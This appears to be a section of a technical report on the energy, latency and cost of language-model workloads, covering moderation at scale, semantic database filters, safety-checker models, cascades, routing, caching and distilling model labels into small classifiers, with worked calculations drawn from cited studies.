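Moderation of public posts has a tighter deadline. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a 9-billion-weight model for labelling content, explains that a system checking every post before it appears has to be very fast, which limits its accuracy, while one checking afterwards can't stop people from seeing harmful posts in the meantime. Moderation also brings in no revenue, so platforms are always under pressure to spend less on it.

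Video takes more tokens. In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe moderation at TikTok, where users upload hundreds of millions of videos a day. If there are 300 million and each becomes 5,000 tokens, a 7B model like theirs would need roughly 0.6 megawatts to answer one question about each video. Asking separately about 12 kinds of violation would take about 7 megawatts, unless the software processed each video once and reused the result. The researchers call running the model on every video prohibitively expensive, which at these volumes seems to reflect budgets more than a physical limit.

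### A condition on every row of a table

Several database companies now let users write conditions in plain language, such as "the review is positive", which the database checks by calling a language model for each row. Liskowski (2026), in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL*, says one such condition on a million-row table can trigger hundreds of thousands of calls and take hours.

The 4B model would use only about 5.6 kilowatt-hours to read ten million reviews of 100 tokens each, or a billion tokens in all. But a single H200 would take nearly five hours to read them. To answer in ten seconds, the database would need about 1,700 of the chips, which would sit idle once the query ended. A conventional condition, such as "age is at least 18", needs one four-byte number per row, and ordinary server memory can deliver ten million of those in about a millisecond.

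### Control loops

Some machines have to correct themselves every millisecond, for example to keep a motor at the right speed. By the power test, the 4B model would need only 2 kilowatts, but an H200 takes 1.7 milliseconds just to read the model's weights once at 16 bits, which is already too slow. Shrinking the weights doesn't reduce the total time proportionally, because software overhead also takes time. In Yan and colleagues' text compression tests, each call to a half-billion-weight model took around 15 milliseconds on an H100.

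The hard-wired Taalas HC1 comes closest, at 59 microseconds per output token. If it processes input at the same speed, a 100-token sensor reading would still take about 6 milliseconds.

A language model in the cloud is far too slow to control a moving car. At the response times of 0.8 to 4.0 seconds that Severo and colleagues cite, a car at 108 kilometres an hour would travel 24 to 120 metres before the answer arrived. Designers can split such a job by speed, with a conventional controller running the control loop and a language model occasionally changing the controller's goals. Severo and colleagues describe a network intrusion detection system built this way, SCALA-NIDS. A conventional detector processes the network traffic, while the language model monitors overall statistics and chooses from a limited set of adjustments. The system checks each adjustment before applying it.

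### A second model as a safety check

Operators of chat services can run a second model that reads every question and answer and blocks harmful ones. The extra energy this uses depends mainly on the second model's size and whether it writes anything. The next table assumes a question and an answer of 500 tokens each. At 0.24 joules per input token and 0.44 per output token, a 70B chat model on a busy server uses about 340 joules to read the question and write the answer.

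| Checker | Joules per check | Added energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model, verdict only | 20 | 6% |
| 70B model, verdict only | 240 | 71% |
| 70B model, with 300 tokens of reasoning | 372 | 109% |

A small checker would therefore add only about 5.7 megawatt-hours a day to a service handling a billion daily queries, less than 1 percent of the 730 that Oviedo and colleagues estimate such a service uses. A checker as capable as the model it checks nearly doubles the energy use, and more than doubles it if it reasons first.

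Checking an agent can use much more energy because the text keeps growing. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, a checker that rereads the whole record after every step reads about 5 million tokens, which uses 17 Wh on the 4B model's chip. If the server keeps the KV cache from the previous check, the total falls to about 1 Wh. Ma and colleagues measured less than 0.5 millijoules per input token when the text was already in the cache.

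The checks also take time. At full speed, an H200 running the 4B model reads a 500-token question in about 9 milliseconds, which few users would notice. Checking the answer can cause a more noticeable delay. If the main model writes 50 tokens a second and the service waits for a complete 500-token answer before checking it, the user sees nothing for ten seconds. The service can instead check the text in short pieces as it appears, but then the user may have read the beginning of a harmful answer before the checker stops it.

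### Cascades

Calling the model less often can save far more energy than adjusting the hardware. Ma and colleagues cut the energy of generating text by up to 32 percent by lowering the GPU's clock speed, with less than 1 percent loss of output. Limiting the GPU's power had almost no effect in most of their tests, because a GPU waiting for memory draws less than half its rated power anyway.

A cascade runs a cheap filter on every item and passes only some of them to the large model. Its energy per item is

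f + p × m

where f is the filter's energy, p is the share of items it passes on, and m is the large model's energy.

TikTok's filter compares each new video with a bank of known violations and passes similar ones to the model. Wang and colleagues report that the filter removed 97.5 percent of the traffic and cut computing to 1.5 percent of what the model would need to process every video. The remaining 2.5 percent of videos would take 2.5 percent of the computing unless they needed less than average, so the two figures don't quite match. The number of videos the system acted on rose by 41 percent.

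As an example, suppose a platform receives 100 million text posts a day of 200 tokens each, and 1 percent break the rules. A 70B model uses 48 joules per post. It catches 90 percent of the violations it reads and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless posts. A naive Bayes filter uses 0.02 joules, passes on 2.5 percent of the posts as TikTok's does, and catches 90 percent of the violations. (The volume and error rates are invented.)

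| | 70B model reads everything | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the 70B model reads | 100 million | 2.5 million |
| Average power | 56 kW | 1.4 kW |
| Violations caught | 900,000 | 810,000 |
| Violations missed | 100,000 | 190,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 990,000 | 16,000 |

The cascade uses a fortieth of the energy but misses nearly twice as many violations, because the large model only checks the posts that the filter passes on. It also flags far fewer harmless posts, although the real number would be higher than 16,000, because the harmless posts that reach the large model are the ones that look most suspicious.

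The filter's own energy use also matters. A filter based on sentence embeddings, at the 2.3 joules per text that Zschache and Hartwig measured, would raise the power to 4 kilowatts and use twice as much energy as the 70B model.

A filter can miss kinds of violations it wasn't designed to catch. A new kind may resemble nothing in TikTok's bank, and Wang and colleagues concede that their filter can miss violations. Their accuracy tests couldn't count those misses because they only used videos the filter had passed on to the large model. An operator can estimate the number of misses by also sending the large model a small random sample of the items the filter didn't pass on.

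### Thresholds and failed guarantees

Databases use cascades with two thresholds. A small model scores each row from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to meet the query's condition. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the database rejects rows below 0.1, accepts those at 0.9 or above, and sends the rest to the large model. Moving the thresholds further apart reduces errors but sends more rows to the large model.

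Liskowski, of the database company Snowflake, used six datasets to test two ways of setting the thresholds. At their best settings, both scored at least 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines the share of matching rows found with the share of accepted rows that match. One reached that score with up to 58 percent fewer calls to the large model than an earlier system, LOTUS. The saving depends on how hard the condition is to judge. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) found that every method it compared needed more calls to reach the same accuracy on harder conditions.

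Some systems are designed to guarantee a minimum accuracy, but they often fall short. *ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) tested cascades on 42 benchmarks. Each cascade had to find at least 95 percent of the matching rows, and at least 95 percent of the rows it accepted had to be correct. It could miss these targets in at most 5 percent of runs. One system, LOTUS, exceeded that failure rate on 90.5 percent of the benchmarks, and in the worst case fell more than 76 percentage points short of the target. Another, ScaleDoc, failed to meet its guarantee on 64.3 percent of the benchmarks.

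This is partly because these systems try many thresholds on a small sample and keep one that seems to work. If each of 20 bad thresholds independently has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. The problem is worse when matches are rare. If 1 percent of rows meet the condition, a sample of 500 rows contains only about five matches.

Marchant and colleagues built a method that corrects for this, and found no cases where it or one earlier system, BARGAIN, broke its guarantees. Their method needed up to 5.1 times fewer calls than BARGAIN. But all these guarantees are about agreement with the large model, so a cascade can meet them while repeating the large model's mistakes.

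### Routing

A router picks a model before any model answers, whereas a cascade tries the small model first and passes the question to the large one if needed. If the small model uses a tenth as much energy as the large one and 30 percent of questions need the large one, a cascade uses 40 percent of the energy of sending everything to the large model. A perfect router would use 37 percent, plus the energy to run the router itself. That small advantage disappears if the router often picks the wrong model, which can happen because it has to predict a question's difficulty without seeing an attempt at it. Even an imperfect router can still use much less energy than sending everything to the large model, as in the simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues.

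Liskowski cites earlier work in which cascades of commercial models cut costs by up to 98 percent. The largest saving came on questions that the cheap models could mostly answer.

The same model can also run with or without reasoning. Yang and Armour found that turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. On each of the three machines in their main comparison, at least one model without reasoning scored within five points of the best while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. A router could turn reasoning on only for questions where it changes the answer.

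Using a better model for all the work may save more energy than routing does. In the same tests, Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning averaged 79.5 over seven benchmarks, while IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning averaged 77.6 and used about 27 times as much energy.

### Caching

A server can reuse a KV cache between different users' requests, as well as between an agent's calls, if they begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. The text has to match exactly from the first token, so if a program puts the current time at the top of its instructions, the server has to process everything after it again.

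Coding agents benefit most from caching. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) recorded 15.3 billion input tokens sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus, about 480,000 per request. The cache supplied 99.3 percent of these tokens, which cut the input cost by 88.6 percent from the full price. An open model on the company's own servers got 86.4 percent of its input from the cache.

An operator can also reuse a language model's answers. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that started with 400 million advertising images from 30 days. Google's software picked out suspicious images, removed duplicates and those it had already reviewed, and chose varied examples from the rest. The language model then reviewed about 400,000 images, and the software copied its verdicts to nearly identical ones, which doubled the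 number of violations found. The system labelled roughly twice as many images as an earlier model that didn't use a language model, with fewer false alarms. However, a wrong verdict can be copied to every similar image.

### Why sending less text may not cut the bill

Because agents send so much text, several tools try to shorten it, for example by compressing the output of the programs an agent runs. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested such tools with Claude Code in 2,908 runs on 103 programming tasks. The strongest tool removed 38.4 percent of the tokens in program output, but the bill rose by 6.8 percent.

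Program output accounted for 3.3 percent of the cost, so removing 38.4 percent of that output could reduce the total by at most about 1.3 percent. Most of the bill came from instructions and tool descriptions that the user can't shorten. Cached text costs 1.25 times the normal input price the first time it is sent and a tenth of that normal price each time after.

Shortened output can also make the agent take extra steps to find what is missing. Suppose a tool removes 1,000 tokens from a session of 50,000. The agent would have sent them once at 1.25 times the normal input price and again in three later steps at a tenth of that normal price, so the tool saves the price of 1,000 × (1.25 + 3 × 0.1), or 1,550 normal input tokens. One extra step sends the other 49,000 tokens again at a tenth of the normal price, which costs as much as 4,900 normal input tokens, about three times what the tool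 saved.

### Training a small classifier on a large model's answers

When a query includes a condition written in plain language, Google's database BigQuery can replace most of the language model calls with a classifier that it trains during the query (Chung, Desai and colleagues, 2026, *100x Cost & Latency Reduction*). BigQuery has the language model label a sample of the rows, then trains a linear classifier on sentence embeddings of their text. The classifier labels the rest of the table on ordinary processors.

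The table gives the savings for Amazon reviews, compared with calling the language model for every row.

| Rows | Cost saving, embeddings already stored | Cost saving, new embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9-fold | 2-fold |
| 100,000 | 81-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1 million | 422-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 10 million | 728-fold | 2.5-fold |

The figures for stored embeddings closely fit a simple formula. For n rows, the query costs as much as

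1,110 + n / 790

calls to the language model. The fixed part is mostly labelling, and each further row costs about 1/790 of a call, so the saving can't exceed about 790-fold however large the table is. Without stored embeddings, the database has to run an embedding model on every row, which costs roughly a third as much as the language model.

Whether the classifier or the language model is more accurate depends on the task. In a test on 1,115 emails, the classifier sorted spam correctly 98 to 99 percent of the time and the language model 96 percent. For judging whether a text supports a claim, the classifier's F1 score was 0.78 and the language model's was 0.85. For identifying emotions, the scores were 0.43 and 0.48. Neither was useful for finding posts about anxiety, with scores of 0.21 and 0.23.

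The database goes back to the language model if the classifier's accuracy on the sample is too far below the language model's, for example by more than 10 percentage points. But for queries like these, the database compares them on the same rows it used to train the classifier, and a classifier usually does better on those than on new rows. Chung, Desai and colleagues also warn that a classifier prepared in advance needs regular retraining as the data changes.

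### Programs that a model writes once

For jobs that follow fixed rules, a language model can write a conventional program, which then does the work. Suppose a company wants the date from each of 10 million invoices. With 300 input and 10 output tokens per invoice, a 70B model on a busy server would use 76 joules on each, or about 210 kilowatt-hours in total. If an agent session to write the program takes 28 watt-hours, the estimate given earlier for ten long requests, it uses as much energy as the model would use to process about 1,300 invoices directly. Running the program might take 10 microseconds per invoice on a 10-watt processor core, or less than a third of a watt-hour for all 10 million.

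The program works only on cases its rules cover. One written for dates like "5 December 2026" may miss the same date written as "12/05/26", or may read it as 12 May. The company can send invoices with no recognisable date back to the language model, as in a cascade, but this doesn't catch misread dates, because they look like correct ones.

Weinberger and Hozez found an error of this kind in their tests. A search tool normally prints one result per line, and shell commands counted the lines to get the number of results. When a compression tool replaced the results with a ranked summary, the commands counted the summary's lines and gave a wrong answer with no error message.

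Generated code therefore needs testing on real data. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen invoices and finds no mistakes, the program's error rate is probably below 1 percent, because a program that fails 1 percent of the time would pass this test only about one time in 20. An error rate just under 1 percent could still mean nearly 100,000 wrong dates out of 10 million. Confirming a rate below 0.1 percent in the same way would take about 3,000 invoices, or 25 hours of work at 30 seconds each.
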